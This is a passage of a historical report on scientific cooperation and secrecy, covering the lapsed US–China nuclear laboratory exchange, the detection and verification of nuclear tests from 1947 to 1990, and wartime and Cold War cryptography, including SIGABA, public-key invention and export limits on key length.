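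American officials and members of Congress made the exchange hard to continue in any case by strongly discouraging contact with China. In April, Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called for a "tourniquet" to stop secrets flowing out of the laboratories.

### Why the exchange did not return

By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons laboratories for the Energy Department, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted another letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries.

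In 2005 and 2006, Brooks tried to get other officials to agree that the work had been legal and mutually beneficial. They agreed that it had been legal but would not call it mutually beneficial, because the Cox Report had convinced many of them that only China had gained. Brooks then told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not compromise. Before 1999 ordinary Chinese people knew little about their country's weapons scientists, and many then believed the American claim that these scientists had succeeded by stealing. Even relatives and friends of the programme's pioneers seemed to believe it. The two conditions would have cleared the scientists' names, at least on paper. The Obama administration, which came next, also supported renewed exchanges but would not put the words in writing.

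The two sides also wanted different things. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The academy cared more about basic science that would help it maintain warheads without testing. Hecker thought such work could stay unclassified and proposed subjects such as computer modelling and how materials deform under rapid stress. These subjects also matter to weapon designers, so American officials had reason to be cautious even if they rejected the Cox Report.

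Hecker's account of what China gained from contact strengthens that concern. He argues that Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, organised research and tested computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines. Hecker uses this to question whether theft explains China's success. But if he is right, China learned something more lasting from open contact than it could have from a stolen design, and no classification rule would have prevented that.

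### The work that continued

Civilian cooperation survived because it ran through other agencies and under another agreement. In 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of nuclear material protection at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which Brooks attended. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) also describes a joint assessment of security at two of the institute's facilities. Before the 2008 Olympics, specialists from both countries improved the protection of radioactive sources at sites near the Beijing venues. Terrorists could have used these sources in a "dirty bomb" to spread contamination. Pregenzer counts seven sites, while Hecker counts 11 facilities at eight sites. By 2011 the two countries were also installing equipment to detect nuclear material in shipping containers at Shanghai and Hong Kong.

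In January 2011 the United States and China agreed to build the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Chinese and American experts designed it together and based its testing facilities largely on Sandia's. Hecker considers it one of the most modern training centres of its kind.

Some contact with the weapons academy also resumed outside government. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes workshops that Stanford held from 2014 with Chinese analysts, many of them from the academy. Participants worked through imagined terrorist attacks and discussed how to verify the dismantling of North Korea's nuclear programme. The pandemic stopped the meetings in 2020.

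The civilian work also had critics. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Ford (2019), then an assistant secretary of state, defended the American government's October 2018 decision to sharply restrict civilian nuclear exports to China. He argued that China's nuclear industry stole foreign technology and passed it to the armed forces, and that the United States had been too trusting. His argument concerned reactors and the companies that build them, so it does not settle whether scientists should discuss security. He also warned that Chinese regulators could not keep up with the industry's growth, which might be a reason for American regulators to keep talking to them.

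In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations met at the Beijing centre to discuss AI in nuclear security, the protection of new kinds of reactor and ways to discourage attacks on nuclear plants. The group has met several times since 2018, but its members cannot commit their governments to anything.

China's weapons scientists also worked with Russia's. Russian specialists travelled to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind that weapons researchers use in high-pressure experiments. In 2020 the head of the Chinese academy wrote to Russia's two main weapons laboratories about their long and continuing cooperation. Hecker pieced this together from Russian publications and remarks by colleagues in both countries, and he says little is known about the cooperation. It seems to have concentrated on science relevant to weapons rather than on security or safety. It began before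 the American exchange, so the events of 1999 did not cause it, but they left Russia's weapons establishment as the only foreign one known to be working closely with China's.

### What the break cost

The clearest loss was American knowledge of the Chinese weapons complex. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, had told the Cox committee in October 1998 that the exchange gave the United States "perhaps its only window" on China's programme. Hecker toured the academy's laboratories in 1994 but now relies on open sources to describe its new facilities. He estimates that China has perhaps 600 warheads, up from a few hundred, and American officials have few direct contacts with the people who build them. Academic meetings preserved some personal relationships, but they took place at universities and conferences rather than inside the weapons laboratories.

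The effect on the security of China's weapons material is less certain. Hecker believes that better practices spread from the China Institute of Atomic Energy to the military sites, and that the break slowed their improvement. But he admits that Americans do not know how much the sites adopted, because they lost direct contact with them.

The claim that the break made Chinese warheads less safe is conjecture. Hecker says that the two sides had begun tentative discussions of warhead safety, and he hoped that success with safeguards would lead to real cooperation on it. But the State Department had left the subject off the approved list, and Congress had barred the Energy Department from paying for such work more than two years before the exchange collapsed. China had also tested safer explosives by then. American engineers might have helped make later Chinese warheads safer, but Congress would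 have had to change the law first.

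## Detecting and verifying nuclear tests

After 1999 American scientists no longer saw inside China's weapons laboratories, but American instruments could still have detected a Chinese nuclear test. A nuclear explosion sends radioactive dust, sound and shock waves across borders, so other countries can often detect it without help from the government responsible. Tests that are small or deep underground are harder to detect, and it is harder still to measure exactly how powerful a test was. Allies can do both better by pooling their measurements, and rivals can do so by letting each other's scientists put instruments near the explosion, but cutting off scientific collaboration may prevent either.

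### How dust and shock waves reveal a test

When a bomb goes off in the air, its uranium or plutonium nuclei split into lighter radioactive ones, called fission products. These condense into fine particles, which the wind may carry for thousands of miles. An aircraft can collect them on filter paper. Chemists then dissolve the paper, separate out elements such as barium, cerium and molybdenum, and measure how quickly the radioactivity of each is fading. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* explains that this lets them calculate when each formed. A bomb makes them all at once, whereas a reactor makes them over weeks or months. Plutonium and uranium left in the dust also show what kind of bomb it was.

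A deep underground test may release no dust, so analysts depend on seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismic station records a push first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. Analysts need clear records from several directions to tell the difference, and the waves from a small explosion may be too faint. They can also use the size of the waves to estimate the bomb's yield, its explosive power in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), but the estimate depends on how well the rock under the test site carries the waves.

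### Why Area 5 began late

The modus vivendi listed the detection of a distant nuclear explosion as its fifth area of exchange, and officials called it Area 5. Six months later, in July 1948, work on it had not begun. According to the Department of State minutes, Donald Carpenter, who spoke for the American armed services on atomic matters, told the Combined Policy Committee that he regretted the delay. He said the Defense Department was responsible and promised to have the matter dealt with promptly. British and American specialists discussed Area 5 on 2 and 3 September.

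The McMahon Act had left the allies with no such channel in 1947, but the Americans had no detection system and so had little to share. The Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, had proposed a detection committee that March. In the group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), sent to the Secretary of War on 30 June, the committee pointed out that parts of a detection system could also track radioactive clouds. The group's director expected a working system to take two years, which Lilienthal called unacceptable. Strauss, who later resisted sharing reactor data with Britain, pressed hardest for speed. When he told Forrestal, then Navy Secretary, that nobody was watching for a Soviet test, Forrestal could hardly believe it.

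In September 1947 Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting nuclear tests. Many of the best-qualified people doubted that anyone could do it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, thought that dust from a bomb exploded high in the air would be too sparse and too fine to catch. An advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that December. In March 1948 Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into larger particles. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right, and regular sampling flights from Alaska began in April 1949.

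Much of the secrecy that got in the way was between Americans. The Naval Research Laboratory had its own detection method, collecting radioactive dust from rainwater. In *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, three of its scientists, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, recalled that they sent the Air Force all their technical information and got little back. Two of them found American fallout in rainwater cisterns in the Virgin Islands and wrote a report on it. Officials classified the report Top Secret, so the two men could not read their own work until they obtained higher clearances. The three may have resented losing a budget fight, in which the Navy asked for $80,000 for rain stations and the Air Force wanted $32 million for flights. Still, nothing in their account suggests that more contact with Britain would have removed these obstacles.

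### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska came back with radioactive filter paper. Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, describes this as the new detection system's 112th alert, after 111 with natural causes. The plane was on a routine flight for a system built to detect such a test, although O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the Shadow*, calls the discovery accidental.

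The United States alerted Britain when the radioactive air was about to pass north of Scotland, and special British flights collected more of the dust. Britain's next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so without the warning it might have missed important evidence. A panel under Vannevar Bush then considered the British results alongside those from Tracerlab, Los Alamos and the Navy. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, cited British agreement when he told the Defense Secretary on 22 September that an atomic bomb had gone off in Asia between 26 and 29 August.

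O'Daly thinks that without the American flight and cooperation with Britain, the West could have taken much longer to learn of the bomb. The American flight deserves most of the credit. John Manley, associate director of Los Alamos, later said that 95 per cent of the experts analysing the data were convinced by 14 September, and the Americans had many samples of their own. The British samples made the conclusion more secure and helped the two governments agree on it.

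Truman learned of the finding around 20 September and announced it on the 23rd, in a statement that the Truman Library (1949) reproduces. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes on Interviews with the President*, he waited partly because Britain had told him that it meant to devalue the pound on 18 September, and he thought two shocks at once would be too much.

Cooperation also exposed secrets. Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect their test, and they learned how it had done so from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington who was spying for them. But as Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]* points out, they still could not hide explosions in the atmosphere, and the Americans went on detecting them.

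Detecting a nuclear test was easier than predicting one. Three days before Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The McMahon Act made it harder for British intelligence to judge Soviet progress, and British analysts did not predict the date accurately either. But the Americans got the date wrong even with all their own data, so sharing more of it would probably not have helped the British get it right.

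### Sampling the clouds from American tests

The 1949 test persuaded some Americans that Britain was worth consulting. In the State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), Karl Compton, who directed military research, said that British scientists should be especially helpful in finding out what was happening in Russia.

By 1952 the United States, Britain and Canada were using American tests to practise detection. In *Memorandum for the File*, Arneson (1952) describes telling British and Canadian officials on 24 October that the Ivy tests in the Pacific would consist of two explosions, starting early in November. The Air Force's detection office would later send the exact times and weather conditions so that British and Canadian aircraft could intercept the clouds. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted this as necessary for Area 5. Arneson noted that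 "no inkling was given, or asked, as to the nature of either shot".

The first was the hydrogen device that the United States exploded on 1 November. American chemists found two unknown elements in its dust, later named einsteinium and fermium, which only an extraordinarily dense burst of neutrons could have produced. A British chemist with a good sample might therefore have learned something that Arneson was not allowed to say. In February 1954, three days before the next series of hydrogen bomb tests began, Captain Brunson's *Exchange of Information under Area 5* (1954) authorised the detection office to give Britain filter papers exposed during the series. Congress still barred the sharing of weapon designs, but officials were clearly willing to let Britain examine the debris. Neither document establishes what the British learned from it.

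Allied data mattered even more for tracking Soviet production. Dissolving reactor fuel to extract plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. American scientists measured the gas in the atmosphere and tried to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made, which required subtracting the krypton-85 from all non-Soviet plants. They could get figures from the British and Canadians under the exchange, but not from France, whose plants were soon releasing the gas too.

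France was an ally outside the exchange, and in 1961 American officials drew up a proposal to monitor its underground tests in Algeria secretly from Libya. Burr does not know whether they carried it out. Pakistan was also outside the exchange, and after China's first test in 1964 its president, Ayub Khan, would not let American sampling planes use its airfields because he did not want to offend China.

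The cut-off therefore complicated detection but probably did not delay it. American disorganisation and doubts about the method took up most of 1947 and 1948. By the time the Soviet Union tested a bomb, cooperation under Area 5 was working well enough for the United States to warn Britain in time.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

Fallout from tests in the 1950s alarmed people around the world, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed that experts should first study whether anyone could police a ban. An American working group under James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had already looked at the technical side. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the group did not address whether the United States should stop testing.

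The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk, who had authorised Cyril Smith's ill-fated trip to Harwell ten years earlier, led a Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Herbert Scoville, a CIA science official, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the agency's readers, that the Soviet scientists tended to make detection sound easy by relying on simplified theory, while the Western scientists relied on measurements. When the Soviets gave optimistic figures for how far away instruments could detect an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the true ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

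Underground tests were the hardest problem. The United States had exploded a bomb, Rainier, inside a Nevada mountain in September 1957. Its seismic records persuaded the Soviet scientists, who had little experience of telling explosions from earthquakes, that this was difficult. The delegates agreed that at least five stations would have to record a clear first movement. The West first proposed about 650 stations to identify underground explosions as small as one kiloton, and the Soviet side proposed 100.

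They settled on a less sensitive system of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would identify at least 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. It would still leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of that size each year. Inspectors would have to visit those sites and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The Soviet Union would have to accept 15 to 20 stations on its territory, each with 30 or more specialists.

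Scoville thought the Soviet government had made these concessions for political reasons. Its delegates resisted aircraft sampling for weeks, apparently while waiting for instructions, and then gave way. Before the conference, many American delegates had believed the Soviet government meant to keep testing in secret while a ban held back the West. But the Soviet delegates pushed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted. Scoville concluded that the Soviet government would openly abandon a test ban rather than risk being caught breaking it. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961.

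### The dispute over underground tests

The experts' agreement lasted a few months. New American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker first movements than the scientists had expected from Rainier, so the proposed network would have left many more events unidentified. When American negotiators presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side at first refused to discuss it. Experts from both countries met again that November but could not agree on what the data meant.

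American physicists also worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. In theory this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. When the United States tried it in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was weaker by a factor of about 70, a reduction still large enough to hide a small test among earthquakes.

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many sites inspectors could visit each year. The Americans wanted seven, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. That summer the two countries and Britain left underground tests out of their treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering another's territory.

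The next treaty raised the question of yield. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic stations, and as late as 1957 American officials had said their estimates were usually reliable only to within a factor of two. The rock made this harder. The deep rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries them well. Seismologists later arrived at roughly these relations between the magnitude of the waves, *m*, and the yield in kilotons, *Y*:

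- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A seismic magnitude of 6.0 means about 370 kilotons in Nevada but only about 117 in Kazakhstan. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about how much. If the correction was too small, a legal Soviet test looked like a violation, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

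Under the 1974 treaty, each country would tell the other the yields of some past tests so that the other's analysts could calibrate their records, but only once both had ratified it. The United States did not ratify the treaty, partly because officials doubted that they could verify it, so they did not receive the data that would have eased their doubts.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side would help run three seismic stations near the other's main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Council, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, arranged it without the American government. By July, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, one of three sites within about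 250 kilometres of the Soviet test area. Joint work on earthquakes had continued through the suspension of the early 1980s, so seismologists in the two countries already knew each other.

The stations recorded no Soviet nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and, when it resumed in February 1987, required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each explosion. The scientists could still measure the ground's natural shaking and how well the rock carried waves from earthquakes and mines. In September 1987 Soviet crews set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes for them to record. The sites were quiet, and the rock carried high-frequency waves efficiently, which helps analysts pick out small explosions. The results also supported a larger correction to estimates of Soviet yields.

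In April 1986, a month before the agreement on the stations, the New York Times reported that the CIA had changed its method and lowered its estimates of the yields of Soviet tests, so the stations did not start that revision. The stations gave independent scientists evidence that they could publish and others could check. Burr counts them among the developments that gradually reduced the secrecy around test detection.

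### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yield at the test site with a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole near the bomb. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed the echoes to track how much of it was left. Engineers could then calculate the speed of the shock wave through the rock, and from that the yield.

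The two governments agreed in 1987 to begin talks on verifying the old treaties, and at the Moscow summit in May 1988 they signed an agreement on a joint experiment. Each would explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons while specialists from the other side measured it at the site and with distant seismic stations. Specialists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

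The Soviet explosion registered a magnitude of about 6.0. Under the uncorrected Nevada relation between magnitude and yield, it would have far exceeded the treaty limit, but its yield was within the agreed range. Seismic estimates with the right correction closely matched the cable measurements. The experiment confirmed that the on-site method worked and that seismologists could do nearly as well from far away once they had an explosion of known yield to calibrate against.

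Critics thought the administration was using the cable to avoid a complete test ban. An inspector cannot put a cable next to a bomb that nobody has announced, so the method is useful for checking the size of a permitted test but not for finding a forbidden one. It did help to bring the 1974 treaty into force in December 1990, after the two governments signed new rules that June allowing on-site and seismic measurements of larger tests.

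### Whether contact or agreement came first

Many scientists who took part in these exchanges believe that contact made verification possible. A sceptic could reply that the scientists met because political leaders had already decided to let them, and that the meetings would have achieved nothing without that decision.

Both politics and shared data shaped the 1958 Geneva conference of experts on detecting nuclear tests. Eisenhower and Khrushchev had agreed to the meeting in advance, and Moscow probably decided on the main concessions. But seismic records from Rainier, an American underground test, changed what the Soviet scientists thought was technically true, which instructions from Moscow could not have done. The experts' agreement did not produce a ban. In 1963 the governments banned only the kinds of test they could detect on their own, so the treaty drew little on the experts' plan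 for monitoring stations on each other's soil.

The 1977–1980 talks on a complete test ban are stronger evidence for the sceptic. The Soviet Union agreed in principle to host ten tamper-resistant seismic stations, but the talks lapsed after it invaded Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration declined to resume them in 1982. The engineers knew what they wanted to install but never got permission, so nobody built the stations.

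The 1986 stations are the best case for scientific contact. American scientists were working in Kazakhstan two years before the US government signed an agreement to measure a Soviet test. They still needed Mikhail Gorbachev's approval, and he had his own reasons to give it, since he was urging the United States to join his moratorium on testing. The stations may have made the 1988 experiment easier by getting Soviet officials used to American instruments. But Gorbachev was accepting foreign inspectors under other agreements by then, so his wider change of policy could explain both the stations and the experiment.

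The 1988 experiment followed a political decision and produced measurements that neither country could have made alone. The two governments had earlier agreed to share test data but did not. Had they exchanged a few known yields in 1974, American officials might have spent much less of the next decade arguing about whether the Soviet Union was cheating. This failure to share data is the clearest damage to verification in this history.

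## Cryptography: secrecy, export limits and weaker security

Few countries could make plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone with a computer can study cryptography. A good cipher is also a safety tool. A government that withholds one from an ally leaves the ally's messages easier for others to read, including those the two exchange. If it shares the cipher, an enemy may eventually obtain the design and use it to hide its own messages.

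### The machine the United States kept from Britain

Most cipher machines of the Second World War used rotors, wheels with 26 electrical contacts on each side and wires connecting them. Each keystroke sent a current through several rotors, which turned one letter into another. One or more rotors then moved, which changed the substitution for the next letter. The rotors in Germany's Enigma moved in a regular pattern, which helped Allied codebreakers. In the best American machine, which the Army called SIGABA and the Navy called the ECM, other rotors controlled which of the main ones moved, and the pattern looked random. Mucklow (2015), in *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), found no sign that Germany or Japan ever broke it.

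Britain began asking for the SIGABA cipher machine in 1942. William Friedman, an Army cryptologist, described the dispute over this request in NSA's *Background of Policy in Regard to Making SIGABA Available to the British* (1949). American technicians were certain that an enemy who captured a SIGABA could not read its messages without the day's settings, so they saw no danger to American messages in showing the machine to Britain.

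American officials were more worried about their own codebreaking. NSA's *Replacement of the Present Combined Cipher Machine* (1949), a draft by military communications officials, argued that an ally might be overrun or become an enemy. An enemy could then protect its messages with the American design, and sources of intelligence "may be dried up". The officials also doubted that Britain guarded its cipher equipment as strictly as the American services did.

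Meanwhile the two navies protected their Atlantic convoy messages with a British code, Naval Cypher No. 3. American naval specialists doubted that it was secure, but the British played down these doubts. In September 1942 the head of the US Navy's codebreaking unit called the policy of withholding the ECM "unsound" and asked his superiors to reverse it, but they did not. Early in 1943 the US Navy obtained proof that German codebreakers were reading the convoy messages, and Friedman attributed high convoy losses to this.

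SIGABA might have saved some of those ships, but only if there had been enough machines. By 1943, 5,730 were in service and factories were making more than 300 a month, but the American services still wanted more for themselves. Britain's misplaced confidence in its own code also contributed to the losses.

The British government could not have the SIGABA machine, but Friedman records that on 25 April 1942 officers received permission to show it to Colonel John Tiltman, one of the government's leading cryptologists, and then explained to him how it worked. Mucklow, by contrast, writes that the United States shared none of the machine's principles with Britain.

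### The Combined Cipher Machine

In June 1942 the two countries agreed on a compromise. The US Navy would design adaptors that turned both SIGABA and Typex, the main British machine, into a common machine, the Combined Cipher Machine (CCM). It had five rotors and a simpler way of moving them. Production delays limited it to minor use until November 1943, and all five British and American services adopted it only in April 1944.

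By then the Americans knew that the machine had a serious flaw. According to a history reproduced on Cryptocellar, a website on cipher machines, tests of its period began in Dayton, Ohio, in spring 1943. The period is the number of letters the machine enciphers before its rotors return to their starting point. The designers had intended a period of at least 4,394 letters, but with some rotors it was only 338. When a message is longer than the period, the machine enciphers two parts of it in the same way, and a codebreaker can compare them.

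In June 1943 the Navy limited messages on the Dayton circuit to 100 five-letter groups, or 500 letters. It seems the Navy did not limit other circuits until early 1944. In February 1944 Hugh Alexander, who led the British work on German naval Enigma, learned of the problem on a visit to Washington. He immediately told his colleagues to cut their messages from 200 groups to 70, or 350 letters, which is close to the short period. On one circuit the keys produced the short period on seven days between 12 February and 20 April.

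The fault lay in the notches on the rotors, which controlled when the neighbouring rotors moved. In OP-20-G's *The Period of the CCM* (1944), Navy analysts worked out which arrangements of notches shortened the period, so that operators could avoid rotors with those arrangements. Another fault, which the analysts called a "lobster", sometimes made all the rotors turn together. In March 1945 British mathematicians were still sending the Americans lists of rotors with these faults.

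In July 1944 a US Navy analyst summed up nearly three months of tests in OP-20-GE's *C.C.M., termination of researches on at Arlington Hall* (1944). An enemy who captured a C.C.M. and its rotors had a "small but non-negligible chance" of reading an occasional day's messages, but nobody had found a practical way to read more than scattered days. The analyst thought it unwise to use the machine, unless it was changed, for the most revealing reports drawn from broken German ciphers.

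Withholding SIGABA gave the allies a weaker machine, the CCM, which arrived late. German codebreakers collected CCM messages but made no progress with them.

The secret did not last either. At a meeting in January 1947, Captain Wilson, a British officer, told the Americans that the British understood SIGABA's principles. British cryptographers described them correctly and had already built them into a machine for teleprinter messages. The United States had also supplied Britain with a version of the CCM built on SIGABA's chassis. The US Army then favoured releasing the design, but the Navy refused because it still saw value in protecting the engineering know-how.

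The refusal caused a delay of more than two years. A new British design proved impractical, and the Navy's improvements to the CCM added little security. By July 1949, according to the British chiefs of staff, experts in both countries agreed that the CCM's principles were not secure enough for another emergency. That September, American officials drafted a recommendation to finally disclose SIGABA. They could do so because the Navy already had an improved model whose principles it would keep from Britain. Versions of the CCM stayed in use in NATO until newer American machines replaced them, as Cryptocellar's *The Combined Cipher Machine (CCM)* describes.

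### Two inventions of public-key cryptography

SIGABA and the CCM both needed a secret key at each end, which someone had to deliver in advance. Public-key cryptography removes the need for that delivery. In one form, a person publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private the only key that unlocks it.

Another form lets two strangers create a shared key over an open line. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly chooses 6, raises 5 to the sixth power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly chooses 15, does the same and sends back 19. Alice then raises 19 to the sixth power, and Bob raises 8 to the fifteenth. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 must work out which power Alice or Bob used. This is easy with small numbers but extremely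 slow when the prime number used in place of 23 has hundreds of digits.

Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications, found these methods first. James Ellis wrote two papers in 1970 arguing that such a system was possible. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he took the idea from a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, who had proposed that the person receiving a call drown it out with noise that only they could remove. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described the exchange of powers in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

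Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford University without access to classified research, presented the general idea in June 1976. Ellis read their paper and wrote in July that they had little idea how to make it work. Diffie and Hellman found a way within about a month and published it that November. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which is close to Cocks's method, and they published it in a journal in 1978. RSA relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers quickly but takes far longer to recover them from the product.

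Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes an NSA official as saying in October 1976 that non-secret encryption, as GCHQ called it, "is a 'SECRET' no longer". GCHQ's secrecy had kept the discovery from the public for about six years counting from Ellis's idea, or three counting from Cocks's method. The public probably lost little, since few people yet sent anything valuable between computers. But secrecy did not stop outsiders from finding the same mathematics, and GCHQ has not shown that it put the idea to wide use before they did.

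The American government then benefited from the open work. The NSA later adopted RSA's technique for exchanging keys between its secure telephones, according to the agency's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998). GCHQ acknowledged its own researchers' work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

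### The letter, the secrecy orders and the review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a meeting on cryptography at Cornell University. He warned that federal arms export rules covered the IEEE's articles on encryption and that many of the papers needed government approval before publication. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at Science magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

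Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts how Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer whether he and his students could go ahead. The lawyer thought they could, but told Hellman that if they were convicted, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. At Cornell that October, Hellman presented the papers of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

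A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the use of the export rules within the agency, where it was one of several ideas for keeping cryptography secret.

The government also used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. About six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the office gave no reason, no end date and no instructions for appealing. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After newspapers reported protests over the orders, the government withdrew Davida's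 in June 1978 and the engineers' that October.

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA's director the week of Meyer's letter, first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for offenders. Like the McMahon Act, it would have controlled information that private researchers had produced. The Carter administration and many in Congress wanted less Pentagon control over research and trade, and the bill made no progress.

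Inman then turned to the universities. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel recommended a trial, which began in 1981. Authors would send papers to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. If the agency objected, an author could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by NSA and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the system would lead to compulsory controls.

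By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, and the authors and the agency settled both cases. Wallerstein, who wrote this account for the Corson panel on scientific communication, pointed out that cryptography suited such review unusually well because the field had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

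The review changed very little of what researchers published. The count of 46 does not show whether some authors avoided sensitive subjects or never submitted their papers. Inman said the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

NSA had more influence over research funding. From 1977 it reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. It missed the grant that helped produce RSA because, according to NSA's own history, Rivest had described his plans too generally for the reviewers to see the threat.

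### Forty bits and 512 bits

NSA also influenced the strength of commercial ciphers. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A three-bit key has eight possible values and a four-bit key has 16, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The table gives the time a computer testing a million keys a second would need to try every possible key. On average, it would find the right one in half that time.

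| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 25.5 days |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 8.9 years |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | About 2,280 years |

In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for government and commercial use. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, IBM had planned a 64-bit key and NSA asked for 48 bits. They settled on 56, so trying every possible key would take 1/256 as long as with a 64-bit key. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". He later said that the aim had been to protect companies from competitors, but not from a government with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

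According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, before 1996 the U.S. government restricted exports of encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits by treating them as munitions. Companies could sell stronger products within the United States, so browser makers offered one version at home and a weaker one abroad.

The usual export limit for public-key methods such as RSA was 512 bits. These keys have to be much longer because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every key. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key means factoring a number of about 155 digits into its two primes.

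Neither limit stayed safe for long. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and two supercomputers to find a 40-bit key from an encrypted Netscape browser session in eight days. In 1999 researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number for the first time. Even a 56-bit DES key took only 56 hours to find in 1998, using a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built for less than $250,000.

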